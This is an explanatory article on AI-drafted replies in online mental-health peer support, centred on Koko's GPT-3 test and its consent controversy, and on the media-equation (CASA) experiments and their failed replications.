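# AI-Drafted Empathy in Online Peer Support and the Media Equation

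## How AI came to draft replies in peer support

Online peer support is help that people in distress get over the internet from others who have had similar troubles, most of whom have no clinical training. One person, whom researchers usually call the seeker, posts about a problem, and one or more volunteers, called supporters, write back. In the 2020s, several groups began giving supporters AI models that draft replies or suggest changes to them. The supporters send the result under their own names or handles. Whether this improves the support depends on whether seekers feel cared for by words a machine helped write, and on whether supporters learn to write better replies or just send what the AI drafts.

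### Who replies, and who does not

On a forum, one member starts a thread with a post and others comment beneath it. Reddit hosts many such forums, including r/depression, r/Anxiety and r/SuicideWatch. TalkLife works in much the same way. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021) describes it as the largest peer-to-peer platform for mental health, and it held 10.9 million posts from support seekers and 26.9 million responses when the paper appeared. On 7 Cups, volunteers called listeners talk with seekers in a chat window.

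Koko, a nonprofit that reaches people through messaging apps such as Discord and Telegram, allows less contact than any of these. Its users cannot hold a conversation (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018, *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*). A chatbot, Kokobot, delivers a post of up to 950 characters to a supporter and returns a reply of up to 600. The average reply was about 223 characters, or two to three sentences. In a 2017 survey of 496 users, the mean age was 18.

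The effects of such exchanges on seekers are not fully settled. In *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, forum users said that reading other people's stories made them feel less alone, and that posting their own and getting a kind answer helped more. However, *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums* reports that some trials found better mood while others found no effect on well-being.

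In the online health community studied in *CASS* (2021), a paper on a support chatbot, about 18% of posts got no reply, although half of the first replies that did come arrived within ten minutes. *Developing a novel co‐produced methodology to understand ‘real‐world’ help‐seeking* covers 20 threads by young people who had suffered emotional abuse or neglect, where the first reply took between one hour and 22 days. Young people who advised on that study thought a rushed reply without empathy could discourage someone from asking again. The support service 7 Cups had too few volunteers from the start. Its first listener recalls in Stanford Impact Labs' *What Would It Take to Provide Evidence-Based Emotional Support at Scale?* that the shortage lasted months, until a banner above the chat suggested that people seeking help could help themselves by helping somebody else. 7 Cups now has 564,000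 listeners in 189 countries.

Many of the replies that do arrive are clumsy. When one TalkLife seeker wrote of getting blamed for everything on a day that kept getting worse, a supporter answered, "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start." That exchange comes from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), which applied an automatic measure of empathy to 235,000 TalkLife interactions. Supporters expressed little empathy, and they did not improve with time on the platform. The paper compares them with trained therapists, whose skills also tend to decline without specific feedback.

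Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, interviewed 15 users of mental health forums, 12 of them aged 19 to 24. Eight said they were mainly observers because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. One participant feared saying the wrong thing and triggering the poster. The sample is small, but if it is at all typical, replies are scarce partly because people are uncomfortable writing them, and a language model can draft one in seconds.

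### From a post to a reply

Suppose a student using Koko in October 2022 is sure that she will fail her exams. She opens a private chat with Kokobot on Discord, picks "School" from a list of topics, describes the problem in a few sentences and marks her most negative thought about it. The bot sends this, without her name, to another user, who may well be waiting for help too, because Koko asks people seeking help to answer somebody else's post in the meantime.

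The supporter could now write a reply alone or "With Koko", an option that *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes. Choosing it sent the student's post to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, which wrote a complete reply. The supporter could send the reply unchanged, edit it or discard it. If the supporter sent it, the student received it with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Kokobot" and could then rate it. At least in 2018, the possible ratings were good, ok and bad.

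An AI draft is a complete reply produced before the supporter has written anything, while an AI revision changes text the supporter has already written. In PeerPen, the Reddit-like test site that Kim and colleagues built, the supporter writes a reply and presses "Improve". A model rewrites the reply, and a second pass splits the rewrite into separate suggestions to replace or insert a phrase. The old words appear struck through in red and the new ones in green, and the supporter accepts or ignores each change. HAILEY, an earlier tool for TalkLife supporters, also works on text that the supporter has begun. PeerPen also has a "Generate" button for full drafts, and users can switch between the two. Both buttons use Mistral-7B, a small language model that the developers tuned on exchanges from r/SuicideWatch, using the community's votes as a signal of which replies people preferred.

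Before GPT-3, Kokobot gave supporters much lighter help. It offered a stock opening such as "I've been there", and they added sentences of their own. In 2016, Koko also tried fully automatic replies, which no supporter read before they went out. When a new post came in, the system searched an archive of some 340,000 old replies for one that had answered a similar post and been rated favourably, and Kokobot presented it as its own idea. Users rated 79% of these replies good or ok, but liked fresh replies from peers significantly better. Some replies failed oddly because the archive held first-person stories. The bot could tell a seeker, for example, that it too had struggled with an eating disorder.

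Some supporters find their own AI tools instead of waiting for a platform to provide one. For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, and learned that some use ChatGPT to proofread their messages or look up what to say. One pasted excerpts of real conversations into it to get suggestions. The helpline and the person in crisis would not know that a volunteer was using ChatGPT.

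All of these can look alike to the seeker, who sees a few sentences from a stranger. Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for a message makes its reader feel, whatever its author felt. The older sense of empathy describes the helper. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers, whom Morris and colleagues quote, described being empathic as sensing another person's hurt as that person senses it. Either kind of empathy can occur without the other. The supporter who wrote that tomorrow is a fresh start may have felt a good deal for the seeker, even if the reply didn't make the seeker feel understood, and a model may write a line that makes a reader feel understood without anyone having felt anything.

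Measures of perceived empathy therefore have to come from the reader and ask about more than general quality. Koko's three-point scale does not quite meet the second requirement. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that longer questionnaires drive users away from an app, though they think many users were rating whether they felt understood. The high empathy scores in the PeerPen study have a different limitation, because supporters were rating replies they had just posted themselves.

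### The Koko test

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder and the lead author of the 2018 paper, made the GPT-3 test public in a Twitter thread on 6 January 2023. He wrote that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people, using a "co-pilot" approach in which humans supervised the AI on about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone (p < .001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko nonetheless withdrew the feature quickly. Morris wrote that it stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped compose the messages, and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty."

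His explanation was that "I understand" sounds false from a machine because it has not lived through anything, and that a reply generated in three seconds feels like it has little value, however elegant it is. He compared such a reply to an e-card, which may have the same words as a paper card but doesn't require a trip to the shop.

The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Morris gave a significance level but not the size of the difference in ratings. Supporters chose whether to accept a draft, so those who accepted one may have differed from those who did not, and the posts they answered may have differed too. The number of AI-assisted messages is also uncertain. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that 30,000 were sent, but *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives 30,000 as the number of posts on which Koko offered a draft, and supporters accepted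 about half the time.

If the response time halved to well under a minute, supporters working alone had been taking less than two minutes. With the tool, they would have read a stranger's message, read the draft and sent a reply in well under a minute, which leaves little time for editing. Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, pointed out that Morris never said how many drafts supporters had changed significantly.

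No paper or dataset accompanied the thread, and Morris said Koko had no plan to publish the study. The reference in Neville's essay leads to a different Koko study, a trial of a short online programme meant to get more people to use crisis services.

### Who knew what

Most readers took "once people learned" to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from seekers and then told them. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* described a test run without informing recipients, as did other outlets. Morris began correcting this the next day. He wrote that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 without knowing it and that the feature was opt-in. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) quotes his statement that "Everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days".

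In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris said seekers had known from the start, because each assisted message carried the collaboration line and Koko introduced the idea when people joined. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), a statement he signed, repeats that the seeker saw the notice every time a supporter used GPT-3.

Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports in a feature for *Nature* that supporters saw their own disclaimer before each draft: "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond." They did not know at the time that GPT-3 had written the text. So "everyone knew" is true of the robot helper's existence, but not of its switch to GPT-3.

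Kokobot was the chatbot that greeted seekers, took down their problem and delivered every reply, whoever had written it. It had also been suggesting phrases like "I've been there" to supporters for some time. A seeker who read that a message was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" could reasonably have assumed the bot had done nothing new, particularly on a Discord server whose welcome text promised "real people who truly get you". Grohol called the notice cryptic and saw no way for a seeker to opt out.

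Morris told Gizmodo that the people for whom it stopped working were himself and his team. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) reports that he had meant the peer supporters. Neither account includes the seekers. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* and several news reports repeat the claim that seekers rated the messages lower once they found out that AI had helped write them, but nothing Morris said afterwards supports it.

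If the notice was there all along, the high ratings were for labelled messages. If seekers read and understood the notice, they liked the replies anyway, which counts against the idea that disclosure destroys the benefit. But if they skipped or misread it, they were in effect rating unlabelled text, and their ratings have no bearing on disclosure. Morris also told Vice that seekers could "decide to read or not". If he meant that they could leave an assisted message unopened, those who disliked the idea would have dropped out before rating anything. Koko has released nothing that would show which of these happened, but in none of them did the test show disclosure ending the benefit.

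Morris described something closer to fatigue to reporters. He told Gizmodo that the drafts were well written but formulaic, and that after a while one could pick out the messages to which no human had added anything. He told Vice that this was how it seemed "at least to me". Someone who runs the service and reads hundreds of replies is well placed to notice a pattern. By Morris's totals, the average recipient got about 7.5 assisted replies or about half as many, depending on which count of messages is right, and may not have noticed the pattern.

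Koko had tested a label properly nearly five years before the GPT-3 test. In January 2018 Morris and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 new users to two groups. Everyone received replies written by human peers, but one group read an introduction from Kokobot that included the words "I'm just a robot" and passed the reply off as the bot's own thought. Among users who believed a peer had answered, 60.6% rated the first reply good, compared with 51.6% of those who had the robot introduction. The replies came from the same pool in both groups, so the nine-point difference comes from the attribution, or perhaps from the bot's self-deprecating manner, which Morris and colleagues could not rule out. They also could not check how many users believed the introduction. Still, this was a randomised comparison with published numbers, and it suggests that the robot introduction moderately lowered ratings.

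The 2018 paper also contains most of the explanation Morris offered in 2023: machines lack lived experience, so their empathy may always seem inauthentic; the effort behind a reply may count as much as its substance; and the sociologist Sherry Turkle warned of robots that begin as a solution and end as a usurper. All three points reappear in the thread, some nearly word for word. They may well be right, but Morris held them before the GPT-3 test, so they did not come from it.

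### The dispute over consent

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in research after learning what it involves and what could go wrong. At universities, a committee independent of the researchers, called an institutional review board, checks for this before a study begins. Koko did not go to such a board. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called using the technology without informing users "grossly unethical". Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise concern. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be responsible for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the system.

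Morris replied that every user consents to the terms of the service, that Koko collected no names, phone numbers or email addresses, and that the test had been a product feature. He said that if it had been a university study, it would have been exempt from the consent rules, as earlier Koko research had been.

His legal position seems to have been sound. Edwards first wrote in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that such research is illegal in the United States without consent or a review board's waiver, then corrected the article because the regulation covers only federal research. Gizmodo concluded that Koko neither needed nor received a review board's approval.

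The ethical complaint still stands. Koko's users come looking for help, and most are adolescents, as New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) notes. The psychiatrist John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that people seeking help are owed more disclosure than usual. A line naming a bot they already knew is little disclosure. Morris conceded that whether such work should go through review was an important question, which Koko's clinical advisory board was to discuss. In an interview with Kantor (2025), *We have to reach young people where they are*, he described all of Koko's services as self-guided.

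The test's ratings cannot show whether a reply still makes a seeker feel understood once they know, and have properly taken in, that a machine helped to write it. The media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's claim that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people, gives some reason to think it might. During the row over consent, hardly anyone asked how the drafts affected the supporters. Volunteers took a finished reply about half the time they had the chance. Koko reported how fast those volunteers became and how well their messages scored, but not whether any of them wrote a better reply the next time they had to do it alone.

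## The media equation and its first experiments

Whether a seeker can feel understood by words a machine helped write is part of an older question about how people respond to machines that use language. Reeves and Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, studied this question for much of the 1990s. They used ordinary desktop computers, and in their best-known experiment the screen showed only text and buttons.

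### The claim

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass conclude that "media equal real life." They argue that people's dealings with computers, television and newer media are "fundamentally social and natural", so the rules for how people treat one another also apply to how they treat media. "Social" covers things such as manners, flattery and judgements of personality, while "natural" covers reactions to the physical world. For example, people's attention jumps when something moves towards them, and Reeves and Nass found that a moving picture can have the same effect.

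They wrote that the equation "applies to everyone, it applies often, and it is highly consequential", and reported finding it in children, college students, business people and technology experts. It doesn't require impressive equipment, and people don't outgrow it with age or experience. People respond socially without noticing, even when they think it unreasonable to do so.

The book illustrates this with a story about Shari Lewis, an entertainer who brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, when she testified to the US Congress about television violence. Lewis projected her voice to make a statement as Lamb Chop. When a senator then asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" none of the senators laughed right away.

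Reeves and Nass describe a default response that people can override for a while by thinking about it. This takes effort, and people tend not to manage it when they are tired or busy with something else. Someone watching a horror film can keep repeating that it's only a movie, but will then have trouble following the plot. Reeves and Nass also write that "thinking will not make it go away", which is stronger than the claim they defend a few pages later.

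### Swapping a computer for a person

Reeves and Nass describe their method as a recipe. A researcher picks a social science finding about how people treat each other, for example that people like to be praised by others even if they don't deserve it. Replacing one of the people with a computer turns this into a prediction that people will like a computer that flatters them. The researcher then repeats the original experiment with a computer tutor in place of the human tutor who praised the students, using the same kinds of measures. If the results match the original ones, they support the media equation. This research programme is called CASA, for "computers are social actors".

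Nass used this method for years. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, written with Yen, he recalls searching the literature for simple tactics that unpopular people use to make friends, and finding that the most powerful was to create a scapegoat. He then designed a new version of Clippy, the widely disliked animated paper clip that offered help in Microsoft's office software. When a user marked a suggestion as unhelpful, the new version displayed an angry message with a proposal to complain to Microsoft.

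An advantage of the method is that participants don't have to explain their own behaviour. If their social responses to machines are unconscious, they won't report them in surveys or interviews, but comparing two randomly assigned groups will still reveal them.

The method usually takes its evidence about how people treat each other from older literature and tests only how they treat computers. The experiment can therefore show that an effect runs in the same direction with computers as with people, but not that it is equally strong, which a claim of equality requires. In his review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish, a researcher at Apple, made the more basic objection that the borrowed rules were exceptionally broad and ignored the rich context in which people behave socially. If nobody has worked out what "flattery" is between people, it is hard to know what it means for the same rule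 to hold for a computer.

### The politeness experiment

The best-known CASA experiment starts from a rule of politeness, that people judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the judgment. Ed Koch, a mayor of New York, liked to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell him he was doing fine, but might give a newspaper's pollster a less kind answer. Reeves and Nass drew two predictions from this. People should rate a computer more highly when they answer questions about its performance on that same computer than when they answer on a different one. Their answers on the same computer should also be more alike, because politeness pushes everyone towards the same reply, while honest opinions vary.

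Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published the experiment in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney reported it at greater length in *Are people polite to computers?* (1999). Heyselaar (2023) repeated it using the 1999 procedure, which *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* describes in full. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part in the original experiment, ten in each of three groups. Each student worked alone at a computer through three sessions and then evaluated the computer.

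In the tutoring session, the computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student rated how much they knew about it on a three-point scale. The experimenter had told students that the computer would choose facts from a stock of 1,000 to suit what they already knew, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. This story was meant to make students feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

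The test had 12 multiple-choice questions with five options each, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. Students wrongly thought that the computer had drawn the questions at random from a set of 5,000 and that each had a correct answer.

In the scoring session, the computer reviewed the test and told every student that they had got the same eight questions right. With each item, it displayed praise for its own teaching, ending in a line such as "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well," which made it clear that a polite answer would be a favorable one.

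Students then rated how well 21 adjectives described the session, on a scale from 1 to 9. Twelve adjectives were about the tutoring, including "helpful" and "friendly", and nine were about the scoring, including "accurate" and "fair". All students answered the same questions, but one group answered on the computer they had been using, another on an identical computer in the next room and the third on paper.

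The researchers had also removed most cues that might make the computer seem human. It had no face or voice, it never used the students' names, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I".

Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the combined index, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. Their answers also varied less, with a typical standard deviation of 2.0 for an adjective, compared with 2.5 among those who moved. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, all the participants said confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would.

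According to the effect size that Heyselaar reports, about 36% of the variation in the scores is explained by which computer asked the questions. That is a very large effect for such a small change, and groups of ten are too small to estimate it precisely. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 for the 1.1-point gap. The result on spread is less reliable because it treats the 21 adjectives as separate observations, even though the same people rated all of them and a student who finds a session "friendly" will probably find it "warm" too.

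Experiments with groups this small also tend to overstate the effects they find. With ten people in each group, a difference has to be nearly a full standard deviation to pass the usual significance test. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which psychologists call medium, the experiment would have detected it less than one time in five, and would have overstated it whenever it did. Heyselaar calculated that a reliable test for a medium effect needs 64 people per group.

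The follow-ups make it less likely that the result was due to chance. The students who answered on paper were also less positive than those who stayed at the computer, and a second study of 30 people found the same pattern with computers that spoke. Students were no more polite to a voice than to text, and Reeves and Nass took this as a sign that people need very little prompting to respond socially. But it is weak evidence that voices add nothing, because a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

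The details vary between accounts. In *The Media Equation*, the first experiment has 22 people, 22 adjectives and only two groups, and the paper questionnaire is used in a second experiment. The differences don't change the conclusion, but they make it harder to know exactly how many people it is based on.

Another possibility is that the students who stayed at the computer rated it higher because its self-praise was still fresh in their minds, not out of politeness. They had just read on that screen that the computer had performed extremely well, while those who went next door had left the screen behind and those who answered on paper had looked away from it. A version without the self-praise would help separate the two explanations, because a polite person should be kinder to the one who asks even if that person hasn't boasted first.

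### Flattery, voices and tone

Flattery works surprisingly well between people, according to older findings summarised in *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how a computer's messages affect users' mood and choices. People accept flattery even when they know it is insincere, and it puts them in a better mood even when they know it is untrue. They come to like the flatterer and rate the flatterer's performance more highly. The liking disappears when the flattery is so blatant that its motive shows.

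Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tried this with a computer and 41 participants. Each participant thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions, and the computer then guessed the animal. During the task, one group received sincere praise. A second received flattery, meaning praise they knew did not depend on what they did. The third received generic feedback with no praise.

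The flattered participants were in a better mood than the generic group and rated the performance, the interaction, and the computer more highly. They responded much like the people who had received sincere praise.

The difference between flattery and plain feedback is better supported than the similarity between flattery and sincere praise. With only about 14 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the two kinds of praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that a computer's flattery has the same general effects as a person's, but they compared their results with the psychology literature and did not test a human flatterer.

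This is the most suggestive of the early experiments for peer support, because its participants knew the kind words meant nothing and felt better anyway. But they were playing a guessing game, and someone who has just described their worst week to a stranger has more reason to care whether the kindness is real.

Other experiments used social rules about praise. People generally find praise more believable when it comes from someone else, and think better of a person who compliments others than of one who boasts. Nass, Steuer and colleagues (1993), in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, found that computer-literate people applied the same rules to computers. They judged a computer's praise of another computer to be more valid and friendlier than self-praise, and its criticism of another computer to be less friendly than self-criticism.

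For this to happen, people need a way to tell one computer "self" from another, and they seem to have used the voice. Nass, Steuer and colleagues report that participants treated different voices as distinct agents. In a related experiment the same year, Nass and Steuer varied the voice and the computer separately, so a session's evaluation could come in a new voice from the same computer or in the same voice from a new computer. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, note that changing the voice had a larger effect than changing the computer on how accurate and fair people thought the evaluation was.

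People can perceive a personality in a computer from little more than its wording. Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation* describes an experiment in which students worked on a desert survival problem with one of two computers that gave the same amount of help. One, called Max, told them that they "should definitely rate the flashlight higher", while the other, called Linus, suggested that perhaps the flashlight should go higher. Max also always went first and expressed more confidence. Students described Max as domineering and Linus as timid, and they preferred the one more like themselves. They had only some text, a name and the order of turns to judge by, which is about as much as a seeker on Koko has when judging a supporter.

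### Mindless response

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon offered an explanation for all of these results. People have practised social behaviour so often that a few cues trigger it, and they don't consider whether it suits the situation. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) defined mindless behaviour as failing to attend to the very details needed to handle a situation well. Such behaviour looks thoughtful, but the person is following an old script instead of processing new information.

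In Langer and her colleagues' best-known example, an experimenter with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. With no reason given, 60% agreed. When the experimenter added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as with a genuine reason, apparently because it was enough for the request to sound like it had a reason. When the experimenter had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. People now listened to what the reason was, presumably because the favour meant a longer wait.

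On this account, the students in the politeness experiment answered a question about the asker's own performance as they always had. They knew that computers have no feelings, but nothing in the situation made them use that knowledge. Nass and Moon interpreted other findings the same way, including people's gender stereotypes about computers and their higher ratings for programmes on a "specialist" television set. Nass thought the cues that trigger the script include using language, responding to what a user has said before, and filling a role normally held by a person, such as a teacher.

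Researchers disagree about how strongly people respond socially to language without a face or a voice. Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue, neither necessary nor sufficient for a social response, because its effect depends heavily on the wording. Warm, informal language evokes a stronger response than cold, formal language. They class faces and human-sounding voices as stronger cues. This ranking fits poorly with a small experiment in which students were as polite to text as to speech.

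Reeves and Nass also gave an evolutionary reason for this, which is that modern media "engage old brains". For nearly all of the 200,000 years in which modern humans have existed, anything that behaved socially really was a person, so the brain had no need to tell real social partners from imitations. They suggested that people are built to make "the conservative error: When in doubt, treat it as human". Early humans had no such machines to mistake for people, but overlooking a person could have had serious consequences.

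The experiments don't test this argument, though it is plausible. They show that people apply social rules to computers, which they would also do if the habit were entirely learned. Many of these rules are plainly learned, and Reeves and Nass themselves call politeness a centrepiece of childhood socialisation.

These explanations make different predictions about how experience with computers changes the response. Thirty years is far too short for brains to evolve, so an evolved response should be as strong now as in 1994. A learned script might change much faster, as people who use computers every day pick up new habits. The mindless-response account could therefore be right even if the effect fades.

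The early evidence on that last claim is thin. Reeves and Nass deliberately chose experienced computer users, many of whom wrote their own programs, because they were the people most likely to know that a computer has no feelings. The results show that experience did not prevent the effect, but without a comparison group of novices, they can't show that experience made no difference. Heyselaar also points out that these students had mainly used computers for email and word processing. They had rarely used one that behaved socially, so we can learn little from the experiments about people who have talked to such a computer every day for years.

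### What the response is not

The media equation differs from anthropomorphism, the belief that an object has human traits, though the two are easy to confuse. Nass did not distinguish them at first. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a seminar at Stanford in November 1992, he said that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism". By 1996, he and Reeves were calling anthropomorphism rare and denying that it was the basis of their results. Someone who anthropomorphises a computer is polite to it because they think it might mind, whereas the participants in the politeness experiment were polite, or at least generous, while insisting that it could not.

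The distinction is useful, but much of the evidence for it consists of what participants said afterwards. Reeves and Nass distrust such reports when people explain their own behaviour, yet rely on them when people deny believing that a computer has feelings. These positions can largely be reconciled, since people may know their beliefs better than their motives. Still, few Stanford students would admit to an experimenter that they had worried about hurting a computer. Lombard and Xu later suggested that some people respond without thinking while others consciously treat the machine as humanlike.

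A second rival explanation is that users are being polite to the programmer, who may have feelings about the program. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking of a programmer. Their better argument is that the students who moved to a second computer assumed one person had programmed both machines. If these students had been trying to please that person, they would have had as much reason to be polite at the second computer as at the first, but they were not polite there.

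Dourish found their treatment of the question unsatisfying. If he reads an article that annoys him, crumples the newspaper and throws it away, he isn't treating the newspaper as a social actor. A closed office door may change his behaviour, but he isn't responding to the door as if it were a person. Things can carry social meaning because people put it there. This objection is strong against some of the evidence, such as the specialist television result, where viewers may simply have been applying what they knew about American broadcasting. It is weaker against the politeness result, where people gave different answers to the same words on an identical screen.

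Most users never think about the programmer, but an AI draft in peer support reaches the seeker under the name of a volunteer who chose to send it. A seeker who feels cared for by that message may rightly be responding to the volunteer. The 1990s experiments had no one in the volunteer's position.

### What would refute it

Lombard and Xu complain that CASA has never had explicit propositions for researchers to test. If everyone responds socially to even the simplest media, as Reeves and Nass claim, then a single large experiment in which people show no politeness to an ordinary computer should count heavily against the claim. But Reeves and Nass also allow that people can overcome the response by thinking, so a defender can always suggest that the participants in such an experiment were thinking unusually carefully.

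At least one early result did not fit the theory. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, found that putting a person and a computer on the same "blue team" had no effect by itself, although team labels do influence people in human groups. They suggested that a label might not have worked between people either, if those people had known they did not depend on each other. This may be true, but it reinterprets the human finding after the computer experiment failed to reproduce it.

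A fairer test would specify in advance when people should respond mindlessly. Researchers could repeat the politeness experiment and give half the participants a distracting second task, such as remembering a long number. If the response is automatic, distracted participants should be at least as polite as the others, and probably more so, because they have less attention left to remind themselves that it's only a computer. If distraction made the politeness disappear, it would seem deliberate, which would count against the mindless-response account. It would also count against the account if only participants who privately thought computers might have feelings were polite to them.

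Testing whether people treat computers and humans equally requires a different kind of experiment, in which some participants deal with a person and others with a computer under otherwise similar conditions. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared people's behaviour towards an interviewer identified as either a human or a computer. Participants made more interpersonal displays when the interviewer was identified as human, and Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the computer did not merit equal social status. This counts against the media equation as literally stated, but it is compatible with a weaker version in which people treat computers socially, though less so than they treat each other. The weaker version might be enough for AI-drafted replies.

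The early politeness studies also tested an unusual group, Stanford students, in a laboratory, where Dourish argued that the social situation of taking part in an experiment can outweigh whatever the experiment is about. As a less formal test, he pointed to Microsoft's Bob, a home-computer interface with cartoon helpers that used some of Reeves and Nass's work. Most people seemed to regard it as an insult to their intelligence. Bob's unpopularity doesn't refute the theory, since people can respond socially to a character and still find it irritating, as they do with one another. When Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with many more people, 132 in all, the difference between the two computers disappeared.

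## Whether people still treat machines as social actors

Heyselaar ran a direct replication at Radboud University in the Netherlands, keeping to the original script, questionnaire and analysis as closely as she could. Seventy-four participants rated the computer tutor on the machine they had been using, and 58 rated it on an identical machine next door. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7, whereas the original averages were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The spread of answers was nearly the same in her two groups, at 2.2 and 2.1.

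Psychologists often compare experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Judging by its published test statistic, the original experiment had a d of about 1.6. Heyselaar found a d of −0.03, and her sample sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.38 to 0.32. Her result is therefore consistent with a small politeness effect, but not with one close to the size found in 1994.

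### Whether the effect wore off

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage disappeared after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. If she is right, people may stop treating today's chatbots as social actors within a generation.

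She also sorts earlier experiments by how new their technology was. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. The sorting is not very convincing, because few people had used a chatbot in 2003, and it is hard to see why robots would have been new in 2016 but not in 2021.

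Another robot experiment makes the novelty explanation harder to defend. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) ran a conceptual replication of *Are people polite to computers?*, testing the same idea with different materials. It is the only attempt to replicate that paper listed in an atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, and the atlas records it as failed. In the experiment, 107 students at a military university in Munich talked for a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that asked about things like pets and favourite colours while a hidden operator controlled it. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the students how much they had liked Pepper. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of these differences was statistically significant.

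Only five of the students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so by Heyselaar's account most of them should have been polite. However, the result is less decisive than hers. The gap between Pepper and the other robot was in the predicted direction, with a d of 0.41 and a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.88, so a medium or even large effect remains possible. The students also rated the conversation highly whoever asked, and people who enjoyed a conversation don't need to inflate their ratings to be polite.

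A simpler explanation is that the original effect was never as large as it looked. Nobody ran a large version of the experiment in the 1990s, so we can't tell from Heyselaar's data whether the effect faded or was always small. The experiments in between don't clearly show a decline either. When Carolus and colleagues tried the experiment with smartphones in 2018, people rated a phone no more kindly when they answered on that phone than when they answered on another one, although they were harsher when they answered on their own phone.

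Heyselaar concedes several other explanations. She could not get the model of computer that the Stanford students had used, and politeness is only one of the social habits that CASA researchers have studied. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data over a network. If they thought their ratings would reach the first computer, they had a reason to be polite on the second one too.

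The averages fit this last suggestion surprisingly well. If people had stopped being polite, both groups might have given ratings of about 4.5, as the Stanford students did when they moved to another computer. Instead, both averages were close to the score attributed to politeness in the original experiment. The comparison is loose, because the two samples came from different countries and decades and may have liked the tutor to different degrees. Paper answers would have helped, since no computer could read them, but Heyselaar left out the original paper questionnaire because writing on paper may change ratings for other reasons.

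Unless the network explanation is right, her result is evidence against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way, and against their evolutionary explanation for it.

### Two repairs to the theory

Some researchers had started to revise the theory before the replication. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) keeps the idea that people respond to machines mindlessly, but proposes that they now draw on what they have learned from using machines. The share of US households with a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016, and people have had time to learn what works with machines and what machines lack, such as feelings.

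Gambino and colleagues think this experience has given people new scripts, meaning expectations about how a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer at a bar, will go. People may now follow scripts for machines as unthinkingly as they follow scripts for people. The evidence comes mainly from studies that observed the same people over time. In one, children's social responses to robots weakened, and in another, people came to trust a smartphone assistant only over two months of use. Novelty can explain the first result but not the second.

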